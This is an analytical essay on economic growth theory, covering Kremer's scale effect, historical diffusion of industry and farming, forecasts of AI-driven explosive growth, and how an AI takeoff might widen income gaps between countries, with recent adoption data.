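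Distance seems to have mattered more than law in determining when regions industrialized. Badino's doctoral thesis at the University of Genoa, *Essays in Spatial Economics*, traces the spread of industry using more than 120,000 patents that European inventors filed in Britain and the United States between 1835 and 1899. He dates a region's industrial takeoff to the first decade in which the density of patents around it passes a fixed threshold. On the continent, northern France and Belgium took off first, and industry then spread towards southern Germany and northern Italy.

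Badino estimates that doubling a region's distance from London reduces its chance of taking off at any given time by about 86%, while doubling the travel time to the nearest coalfield reduces it by only about 13%. Proximity to London remains the strongest predictor when he uses travel time instead of straight-line distance. He calculated travel times from roads on a 1798 map and rivers that were navigable before industrialisation.

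Patents are a doubtful measure for this purpose, though. An inventor in Brussels was probably more likely to file in London than one in Naples, regardless of how developed local industry was. The density measure also counts patents up to 250 kilometres away, so a region can pass the threshold mainly because of patents in neighbouring regions. Both would help produce a wave in the data spreading out from Britain.

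Badino also tested whether patents in other regions led to more patents locally, giving more weight to nearby and populous regions. The effect was small and positive, but it was no longer statistically significant once he accounted for similarities between neighbouring regions. It became negative when he controlled for how many patents a region already had by 1850. His thesis is therefore better evidence for the order in which regions industrialised than for the claim that knowledge passing between neighbours caused that order.

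Farming had spread across Europe in a similar way, but far more slowly. In 1971, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza used radiocarbon dates from early farming sites to estimate that it advanced by about one kilometre a year. At that speed, farming would take about 2,400 years to get from Greece to Britain. Kremer dates its arrival in Britain to around 4000 BCE, some 1,500 years after rising seas had cut the island off from the continent. Immigrants brought it, and later immigrants brought metalworking around 2300 BCE.

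The regions in Badino's sample are about 1,180 kilometres from London on average, and more than 90% of those in his analysis of timing had passed his threshold by 1900. Counting from 1780, this is roughly ten kilometres a year, about ten times as fast as farming spread. The comparison is loose, because a cluster of patents and a first harvest are very different events. But the difference is plausible, since farming spread largely by whole families moving and settling, while a single emigrant mechanic could set up a cotton mill.

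### Lands cut off by the sea

The best evidence for the scale account comes from places where techniques could not spread. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea over the land bridges that had connected Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. These regions had almost no contact until after 1492. Kremer reasoned that the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster.

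His model also predicts by how much. Suppose every region begins with the same population density d₀. After t years of isolation, the density of a region with land area T is

d = d₀ / (1 − k × d₀ × T × t)

Here d₀ × T is the initial population, and k is how much each additional person adds to the population growth rate. This is the hyperbolic curve with a scale effect of 1. The denominator reaches zero at the explosion date, which comes twice as soon in a region twice as large.

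Kremer chose k to match the population density of the Old World (Eurasia and Africa) in 1500 and then calculated the densities of the other regions:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set k) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
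| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | – |

The regions rank in the same order by technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes their isolation as the longest in human history. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

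Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order by technology as by size. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

These odds overstate the evidence. They are correct only if every order would be equally likely when population has no effect on invention. But a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and either advantage could produce the same ranking. The ranking was also common knowledge long before Kremer proposed the test, and it covers only five cases, one of them an island whose inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier.

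The model predicts the regions' ranking better than their densities. It correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change over 11,500 years, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. The value of k that matches the Old World also implies population growth of about 1.4% a year there in 1500, several times the actual rate, and an infinite population by about 1573. Kremer acknowledges that this k is higher than his regressions suggest. Assuming that the world had 10 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, which is much closer to the actual density.

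As a further check, Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter reports an index, from 0 to 1, of how many of 24 advanced technologies were present in each territory in 1500. The averages are 0.87 for Europe, 0.66 for Asia, 0.32 for Africa, 0.14 for the Americas and 0.12 for Oceania. The Old World is well ahead of the rest, as Kremer would expect, but the Americas score only slightly higher than Oceania despite having far more people. Within the Old World, Europe scores higher than Asia, although Asia had more people.

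### The objection from China and India

The most obvious objection to the scale account is that Europe took off before Asia. If more people have more ideas, China or India should have taken off first. By Kremer's figures, China had 160 million people in 1600, when England had about 4 million. To match China's output of useful ideas, England would have needed 40 times as many per person.

*Law of hyperbolic growth of the human population*, a wiki article, quotes a broader, historical version of this objection from S. V. Tsirel. He argues that most inventions came from individual and often small countries in exceptional periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and England during the industrial revolution, and that huge regions invented very little.

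Kremer largely accepts the point. He replies that institutions affect how inventive people are, and that inventiveness often varies more than population does between countries or over a few centuries. He expects such differences to average out across the whole world over many thousands of years. Tsirel's own list gives this some support, because the leading place keeps changing.

Badino's thesis proposes the Little Ice Age as one such local influence. This cold period, which lasted from roughly the thirteenth to the nineteenth century, would have hurt harvests more in northern Europe than in the south. He argues that northern households had to work longer hours to feed themselves and learned better farming methods as a result. His evidence is mainly a simulation, so the idea remains speculative, but it shows how a shock could favour England for reasons unrelated to its population.

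Kremer's reply is reasonable, but it means his theory can't predict where growth will take off. If inventiveness can differ 40-fold between countries, a country's population is almost no help in predicting whether it will lead. At most, the theory can predict roughly when some region in a group that shares ideas will take off, and Roodman's simulations make even that date uncertain by thousands of years.

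The reply can explain why Britain industrialised before China, but not why China then took another century and a half. In Kremer's model, everyone in contact with Britain should have benefited from the steam engine immediately. He suggests that later research add slow diffusion to the model.

### How the two accounts fit together

The scale account mainly explains why growth sped up somewhere after thousands of years of slow change, which Comin and Mestieri assume happened in 1765. Diffusion, through adoption lags and differences in use, mainly explains why other regions followed decades or centuries later and why many of them stayed poor after they had started.

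With Kremer's original value of k, an isolated America would not have reached its explosion date until after the year 15,000. Even with the larger starting population and a separate sub-Saharan Africa, the date comes more than 6,000 years after Columbus. The exact dates mean little, but differences in scale alone would separate takeoffs by millennia. Large regions actually took off less than two centuries apart, which is hard to explain unless later regions used what earlier ones had invented.

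In a combined model, frontier technology would grow faster as more people or more output contributed to it. Other regions would adopt each technique later and use it less intensively. Local institutions and luck would determine where the first takeoff happened. China's long delay would need a further explanation, such as war or government policy.

The accounts do differ on how to interpret the world curve. In an equation fitted only to the world total, scale has to account for all of the acceleration, including the part that comes from more regions starting to grow. This may be one reason Roodman's scale effect is so much higher than frontier growth implies.

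The fall in adoption lags offers a way to test whether the number of people working with recent techniques strongly affects the pace of invention. Outside the West, lags shrank from about 80 years for the technologies of 1820 to about 14 years for those of the 1980s. As a result, many more people now work with recent techniques and could improve them. If the size of this group had a strong effect, growth in the United States, at the technological frontier, should have kept rising, but it has slowed since 1970. Ideas may have become harder to find as the group grew. The group may also have grown less than the lags suggest, because people who rarely get to use a technology are unlikely to improve it.

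## What each model forecasts for an acceleration caused by AI

More output once led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do people's jobs could restore it, because a richer world can build more computers even if it doesn't raise more children.

Research on whether AI could accelerate growth often concerns *explosive growth*. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines this as growth of 30% a year, about ten times the average since 1900. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years.

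### How machines could bring back the scale effect

Economists call an input *accumulable* if people can get more of it by reinvesting output. Machines are accumulable, and so is technology, because output can fund research. Labour was also accumulable for as long as producing more food made the population grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what would happen if AI made labour accumulable again. When machines can do all the work, output depends only on technology, A, and capital, K, which now includes the computers and robots that replace workers:

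Y = A × K^β

Research improves technology, but with diminishing returns. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research spending eventually makes American technology about 25% better (a factor of 2^0.32) than it would otherwise be.

Suppose the economy doubles both its capital and its research. If β, the exponent on capital, is 1, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much, output rises by a factor of 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The extra output pays for more than another doubling, so growth speeds up. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is above 1, so β must be above 0.68. In today's economy, where people still do most of the work, β is only about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, and growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

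Meeting this condition makes the scale effect B positive, but not necessarily equal to Roodman's 0.55. The new value would depend on how easily machines can multiply and invent, which can't be estimated from the history of human populations.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that Kremer's model of population has the same form as their model of automated production, with people in place of machines. In both, natural resources limit growth. Kremer gave land a weight of one third in production, so each 1% improvement in technology supported 3% more people. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources today at less than 5%. At 5%, each 1% improvement in technology would raise output by 1/0.05, or 20%. If technology improved by 1% a year, fully automated production would grow by 20% a year in the long run, even if AI did not speed up research.

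Automating research alone has a much smaller long-run effect. With Bloom's estimates, technology grows a third as fast as the population before automation and half as fast as the population afterwards. Progress could still speed up temporarily during the transition. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

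Explosive growth might not require better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match one brain costs about $15,000. If that hardware could do an average American worker's job, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by building more of it. But if each digital worker cost $60,000, the economy would, by their formula, have to save more than half of its output to grow that fast.

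A stronger reason for doubt is that AI may not replace people in every essential task. Suppose output requires all tasks in fixed proportions, and people can move to the tasks machines can't do. If AI expands from half of all tasks to 90%, five times as much human labour is available for each remaining task, so output can rise fivefold at most. A fivefold rise over ten years is growth of about 17% a year, but over fifty years it is only 3.3% a year. Growth then slows unless automation continues.

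Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, shortages of energy and land, and a preference for goods made by people. They consider none decisive and give about even odds that widespread automation will bring explosive growth by 2100. But they warn against confidence in this estimate, because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which they were tested.

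### Davidson's case against using Roodman's curve as a forecast

Roodman's fit gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth. Davidson, who worked with Roodman, argues against concluding from this that something must cause such growth soon and that AI is the only plausible cause.

His first objection is that Roodman's equation starts from growth of about 7% in 2020, when frontier economies were growing by about 2% a year. With B = 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate, and going from 7% to 24% takes another 1.8. The equation therefore starts halfway between ordinary and explosive growth, skipping the half that would take longer.

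The time left before the explosion date is 1/(g × B). Growth reaches 30% when about six years are left, so the third column is the second minus six.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to the explosion date | Years to 30% growth | Davidson's median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's equation) | 26 | 20 | 2043 (unadjusted) |
| 3.5% (recent world average) | 52 | 46 | about 2075 |
| 3% | 61 | 55 | – |
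| 2% (frontier) | 91 | 85 | 2110 to 2140 |

Davidson made these adjustments in two ways. The simpler one multiplied Roodman's growth rate by 2/7 at every step, which gave a median of 2110. The other gave dates between 2120 and 2140, depending on an arbitrary choice of timescale. He calls both rough, and they may overcorrect if growth has recently been unusually slow. He would still give the adjusted versions more weight than the original.

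His second, more fundamental objection is that Roodman's curve assumes the feedback from output to population never stopped, so it can't predict when AI might restore that feedback.

The curve may be more useful for what happens afterwards. Davidson considers the unadjusted version a better guide to how fast the world could grow if its population were as large as the economy could support. If AI workers made up for the shortfall in people, growth might quickly rise towards 7% and reach 30% in about twenty years. Starting from 3% with the same scale effect, reaching 30% would take about 55 years. Both figures assume that AI workers multiply and invent much as people did. Factories can double the number of chips in less than a year, while people take a generation to raise, so the historical value of B could easily be far too low. It could also be too high if AI is expensive or new ideas have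 become much harder to find.

Davidson concludes that Roodman's model is good evidence that growth could accelerate dramatically, but says little about when.

### Erdil's forecast from past growth phases

In 2022 Erdil used the lengths of Hanson's two completed growth phases to estimate how long the industrial phase would last. World output doubled about 8.9 times in the hunting phase and 7.5 times in the farming phase. He counted about 10 doublings in the industrial phase so far.

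Erdil assumed that every phase has the same constant chance of ending per doubling, and that nobody knows this chance in advance. Adding up the 26.4 doublings observed so far gives a simple formula for the probability that the present phase lasts at least x more:

(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The formula gives an 86% chance that the phase lasts at least two more doublings, which agrees with Erdil's figure of about a 14% chance that it ends sooner. But his median of roughly 7 more doublings uses a shortcut that assumes a fixed 10% chance of the phase ending at each doubling. The full formula gives a median of about 11. At twenty years per doubling, 7 doublings take about 140 years and 11 take about 220.

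The count of doublings so far is also uncertain, since Roodman's series has only 6.6 between 1820 and 2019. Using that figure lowers the median from 11 to 9.5. The choice of distribution matters more, because the upper end of the forecast rose enormously when Erdil allowed for occasional very long phases. He rejected that version because it gave too much probability to thousands of doublings, which are probably physically impossible.

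Taken alone, what Erdil knew about AI in 2022 pointed to a transition after two to five doublings, or 40 to 100 years. To raise the probability of a transition within two doublings to 50%, the evidence would have to be about six times more likely if such a transition were coming than if it weren't, and he thought it fell far short of that. One reply, which seems right, was that an estimate based on two past phases is so weak that good evidence about AI should easily outweigh it.

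Erdil gave a 65% chance that AI would cause the transition if one came within about a century. He went no higher because a technology nobody has noticed yet might cause it instead. In 1400, for example, industry was not growing especially fast, and few people could have guessed that it would transform the economy.

Past phases suggest a very large acceleration. Output would double every six months if the next step were as large as the one from farming to industrial growth of 3% a year, and every month if it were as large as the one from hunting to farming. By comparison, growth of 30% a year would be only about eight times as fast as today's. Erdil treated sustained growth above 10% as roughly equivalent to a new phase.

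About four doublings would fit between 2022 and 2100. The formula gives a 25% chance of a transition by then, and the shortcut gives 34%. Multiplying by 65% gives a chance of roughly 16–22% for a transition caused by AI, before the slight upward adjustment he made for the evidence about AI. His published odds rose a year later, when he and Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth from AI by 2100, which is a stricter test than 10% growth. Trammell and Korinek also describe a 2025 model by Erdil and colleagues in which near-complete automation of research could arrive within several years. Erdil and colleagues had to guess some of the inputs, so this is not the same as a personal forecast, but it is much sooner than a median of seven doublings.

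### What happens if growth only spreads

Lucas's model predicts no acceleration from AI, because growth at its frontier is fixed at 2% a year. Unless something raises that rate, world growth must eventually fall back to it as poorer countries catch up.

The frontier rate could also decline. If steady technological progress requires a growing number of researchers, as Jones argues, then a stable world population would gradually slow growth everywhere. Under the diffusion account, growth could therefore fall below 2% without AI.

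AI could enter a diffusion model like Lucas's as one more useful technique. If it made every economy 50% more productive and took 30 years to come into full use, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. The acceleration would last only if AI increased the rate at which the frontier improves, and we can't determine from Lucas's equations whether it will.

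### Land in 1800 and labour today

Britain's industrial revolution is an example of how frontier growth can change. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay about AI, builds on the finding by Bouscasse and colleagues that land became less important to British production. The essay notes that rents hardly rose after 1750. They would have risen sharply if the fast-growing economy had still depended on land as much as before.

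The essay suggests that labour now limits growth as land once did. Software and other information industries have grown since about 1970, but the economy still depends on people, much as British towns and workshops grew from 1600 to 1800 while land limited their growth. AI could replace labour as coal replaced land.

This supports the idea that removing a single constraint can speed up growth, but the historical acceleration was modest. British output growth slightly more than tripled, from about 0.6% to 2% a year. The same proportional increase today would raise world growth from 3% to about 10%, far short of explosive growth.

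The essay also argues that faster AI research alone could not transform the economy suddenly. Power stations, factories and data centres take time to build, so even extremely capable software would raise output gradually. If this is right, the speed of an AI takeoff depends more on how quickly these can be built than on how quickly AI research advances.

### How strong the feedback is now

The most direct recent attempt to measure the feedback is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. Better training algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find further improvements. Progress accelerates if

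return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

This is the condition for a positive scale effect, applied to algorithms instead of the whole economy.

They set the first factor to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. This third factor is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

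The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

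Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. With the same growth in research effort, that estimate raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. Their finding that the feedback is too weak is plausible but not well established.

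The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point than older ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even then, growth in world output might not change much. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each result, without becoming equally good at most paid work. The acceleration could also stop early. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double its efficiency. Shortages of computing power or data could also stop the acceleration.

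World economic growth has not accelerated so far. *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), described growth as steady but uneven. In October the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Roodman's equation implies growth of at least 7% for a world economy of this size.

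AI is already affecting these figures, mainly through companies' heavy spending on it, which has helped to offset an energy shock from war in the Middle East. But building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI raises productivity. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* reports that the investment is running ahead of widespread productivity gains. In an IMF scenario where AI disappoints, world growth would be about 1.1% lower than in the main forecast by 2028.

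KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* shows that the improvement expected in 2027 comes from emerging and developing economies, where growth rises from 3.7% to 4.4%. Growth in advanced economies, which are at the frontier, falls from 2.1% to 1.8%. Some of the rise is probably recovery from the war. The rise is consistent with catch-up growth still mattering, and isn't evidence that AI has started a new acceleration.

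### What would count as an early sign

Faster world growth would mean different things in different models. A boom in India could raise the world growth rate for years, but in a diffusion model the rise would only mean that India was catching up. The table lists more specific signs.

| Account | Early sign | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic growth | World growth passes its 1950–1973 average of 4.9% and keeps rising as output rises | 3.1% forecast for the year |
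| Growth phases | One sector keeps growing many times faster than the rest after it has become large | AI is growing fast but is still a small part of the economy |
| Technology diffusion | Income per person grows faster in the richest countries, even after an investment boom ends | Total output in advanced economies forecast to grow by 2.1% |
| Substitution for labour | Wages make up a falling share of costs across AI's whole supply chain | No serious estimate seems to exist |
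| Feedback in AI research | Each point on the capabilities index adds more than about 15% to research effort | About 9%, probably an overestimate |

The supply chain in the fourth row includes chip factories, power stations and construction as well as AI companies. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that AI would end growth's dependence on labour only if AI produced most of the economy's output and this whole chain needed few workers. Labour's share of total income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

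The economist William Nordhaus proposed related tests in 2021. If machines were about to drive growth by themselves, he expected capital to replace labour more easily, growth to rise, and capital's share of income and computers' share of the capital stock to increase strongly. He found little sign of any of this. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 don't change the result, but they point out that an acceleration that starts in AI research would give very little warning in ordinary economic statistics.

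Erdil reached a similar view from past transitions. He thought they became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which today would be less than ten years.

A calculation shows why the warning could be so short. Suppose an AI sector produces 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. World growth starts at 2.5% and reaches 3.5% after three years, which would still seem unremarkable. It then rises to 6.5% after six years, 14% after nine and 26% after twelve, when the AI sector makes up about half of the economy.

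## How AI-driven growth would spread between countries

If AI speeds up growth, only diffusion models, of the two types, can show which countries would gain first and how long the others would wait. When frontier growth sped up after 1800, each year of delay began to leave a country further behind the leaders, and AI could widen that gap more.

Suppose a country always stays ten years behind the frontier. If growth is continuous at 2% a year, the frontier is richer by a factor of e^(0.02 × 10), or about 1.2. At 20% a year, the factor is e^(0.2 × 10), or about 7.4. The lagging country also grows at 20% a year in the second case, so it gets rich quickly, but it would have to cut its lag from ten years to one to keep the ratio at 1.2.

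*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), applies this arithmetic to AI. It begins with Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the techniques of the industrial revolution eventually arrived there. According to the essay, AI will probably widen such gaps again, at least while growth at the frontier is speeding up. The essay's equations come from *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note by Latham-Proença (2026).

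### How automation raises growth at the frontier

Latham-Proença treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest. If capital K is spread evenly over the machines' tasks and labour L, with productivity A, over the people's tasks, output is

Y = (K / f)^f × (A × L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

The fraction f is also the exponent on capital, so it determines how much extra machines add. When machines do 40% of tasks, doubling their number raises output by 32%. When they do 90%, it raises output by 87%, and when they do everything, output doubles. Human labour then no longer limits production, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines:

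growth = investment share × yearly output per unit of machines − depreciation

For this final growth rate, Latham-Proença uses 18% a year, from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their simulation, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and people invest 56% of output. If people invested 25% instead, growth would be only 2.5% a year. Higher returns would probably lead people to invest more, but Latham-Proença is right to call the 18% a benchmark and not an estimate.

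The production formula is also fairly favorable to automation, because the tasks left to people do not limit how high output can go. Once machines do 90% of tasks, using ten times as many machines raises output almost eightfold with no extra human work.

The frontier, which includes China in this scenario, starts at 2% growth and takes 15 years to automate all the tasks people do now. Latham-Proença allows a few years for research and software, then roughly another decade for power supplies, factories and regulation. Growth before depreciation rises by about 13% each time machines take over another tenth of these tasks.

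### Where the lag comes from

A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. In the essay's example, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The robot becomes worth buying in Seattle once its cost falls below $65,000, but the cost must fall another 32-fold before it is worth buying in Lilongwe. If machine costs halve every three years, that further fall takes about 15 years.

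The real difference in labour costs is smaller, because workers in poor countries usually also produce less. But machines cost more to use there. Interest rates are higher, power is less reliable and engineers are scarcer. Latham-Proença combines all this in one formula:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

A country's cost disadvantage is how many times more machines cost there, relative to labour, than at the frontier. If it is tenfold and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is ten years, the value he uses. He has no measurement of the disadvantage, so he relies more on history. By his reading of Comin and Mestieri's data, slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years later than fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years later. He adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively.

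The formula leaves out another likely cause of delay. AI is better at mental work than at physical work, so it can automate more of an economy built on banking, law and software than of one built on farming and mining.

### What a ten-year delay would cost

The following path comes from putting Latham-Proença's central assumptions into his equations. He assumes that poorer countries would grow by 2.5% a year without AI and eventually get the same boost as the frontier.

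| Years since the takeoff began | Growth at the frontier | Growth in countries ten years behind | Income without the delay, relative to income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18% | 18.5% | 4.95 |

The last column compares poorer countries' average income with their own starting level. Even with the delay, it would rise about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 to about $22,000. Without the delay, it would reach about $108,000.

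The scenario covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Latham-Proença estimates that the income they would miss has a present value of $1.25 quadrillion, more than eleven times current annual world output. He estimates that shortening the delay by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion. He warns that the central estimate is too fragile to rely on, and the next table shows why. The ratios in the table come from his formula for the final gap, e^(boost to growth × lag).

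| Change to the central assumptions | Final income ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 |
| Machines take over 75% of people's tasks | 2.7 |
| Machines take over 50% | 1.8 |
| Growth under full automation is 10% | 2.2 |
| Growth under full automation is 30% | 16 |
| The lag is 5 years | 2.2 |
| The lag is 20 years | 25 |

A smaller acceleration would widen the gap between countries much less. The essay cites a rapid-progress scenario from the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI experts expect growth of about 5% in 2050. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5%, a country that started ten years late would fall behind the leader by a factor of only 1.35.

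Latham-Proença points out that a very fast takeoff is also hard to combine with a long lag, because falling machine costs drive both. If costs fell twice as fast, the takeoff would shorten from 15 years to seven and a half, and the lag from ten years to five. The final ratio would be 2.2, so a faster takeoff doesn't necessarily leave poorer countries further behind.

### Whether the gap would close

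In Latham-Proença's model, the gap stops widening after 25 years but does not close. Under Lucas's catch-up formula, a ratio of 4.95 would fall to 2.2 in about 28 years. According to the essay, this kind of convergence is possible but would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anybody can copy, rather than from machines, which have owners and must be bought. The gap would also close if the boost from AI faded, because poorer countries would still be getting their share of it after growth at the frontier had slowed. If growth at the frontier kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening.

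Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, doubted that poorer countries would follow the frontier's path at all. Many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. Comin and Mestieri's findings on intensity of use support him. If machines took over only half of people's tasks in poorer countries, AI would add less than 6 percentage points to growth there, compared with 16 at the frontier. The income gap would then double about every seven years. Latham-Proença accepts that his assumption of an equal boost is probably too optimistic.

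Andersen added that the countries that did catch up usually began with low-wage manufacturing for export, which robots could make unprofitable. According to the essay, trade would mainly help countries that export minerals and energy or attract tourists.

But all this depends on robots automating physical work too. If AI automated only mental work, poorer countries could specialise in physical work, for which they have many young people. The essay concedes that its main argument would then matter much less.

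### Who has used AI so far

Microsoft publishes the most detailed comparison between countries, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. The 2025 figures below come from The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*, the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest figures from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. "North" and "South" are Microsoft's labels for richer and poorer economies.

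| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North relative to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft emphasises, but the ratio has hardly changed. Early in a technology's spread, the percentage-point gap usually widens even when the poorer group follows the same path a few years later.

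AI use in the South rose by about 3 percentage points between the first and last rows of the table. At that pace, it would reach the North's early-2025 level of 22.9% in late 2028, a lag of roughly three and a half years. This is shorter than the six to eight years for the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, and far shorter than the several decades for older technologies. The comparison is rough because the periods differ in length and the historical figures compare the slowest adopters with the fastest.

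Adoption rates also vary widely within each group. In early 2026 the United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%. The United States, which builds many of the leading models, ranked only 21st, at 31.3%. South Africa reached 23.1%, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). TechCentral gives 10.1% for Nigeria, 8.7% for Kenya and less than 8% for Ethiopia.

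The Chinese figure, 16.4%, is probably too low. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports that the estimates rely mainly on Windows computers and lack solid data for China. Microsoft expects China's rate to rise when it adds more AI services to the measure, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

### Access and productive use

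These rates are closer to measuring access than economic use. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* notes that a single visit to any of 19 AI tools counts the same as daily use. Microsoft also counts people, so the figures don't show how many firms have changed how they produce things.

Measures of how heavily people use AI show much larger gaps. In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page. This is partly because people in some countries use other chatbots. Low-income countries are also a much poorer group than Microsoft's Global South, so the 50-fold gap isn't directly comparable with the ratio of about 1.8.

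*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), provides the best evidence on productive use. They used data on how people in different countries used the AI systems of one developer, Anthropic, between January 2025 and February 2026. They estimated the value of this use in each occupation and calculated an index of how concentrated that value is. In developing economies the index is close to 1, which means a small group of professionals generates almost all the value. In high-income economies it averages 0.4 to 0.5, and in many countries it is falling.

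Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time AI saves is worth about $2.7 trillion a year in wages, or 3.4% of GDP. Output may rise by less, since people may not spend the saved hours producing more. Their data also omit people who use other companies' models, so the data could overstate how concentrated AI use is in countries where only professionals use Anthropic's models.

People in poorer countries use Microsoft's Copilot assistant relatively more for homework, self-teaching, writing and coding, while people in richer countries use it relatively more for shopping research and advice, according to Microsoft data reported by Blu Radio. Homework adds nothing to output today, but it could improve the skills that countries need to use AI productively later.

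### Reasons to expect AI to spread quickly

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, whereas a spinning machine had to cross an ocean with someone who knew how to run it. Some models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. These seem to trail the best closed models by months, so a poor country need not wait decades for a new technique to arrive. The Decoder reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek became more popular in Africa after releasing an open model and a free chatbot.

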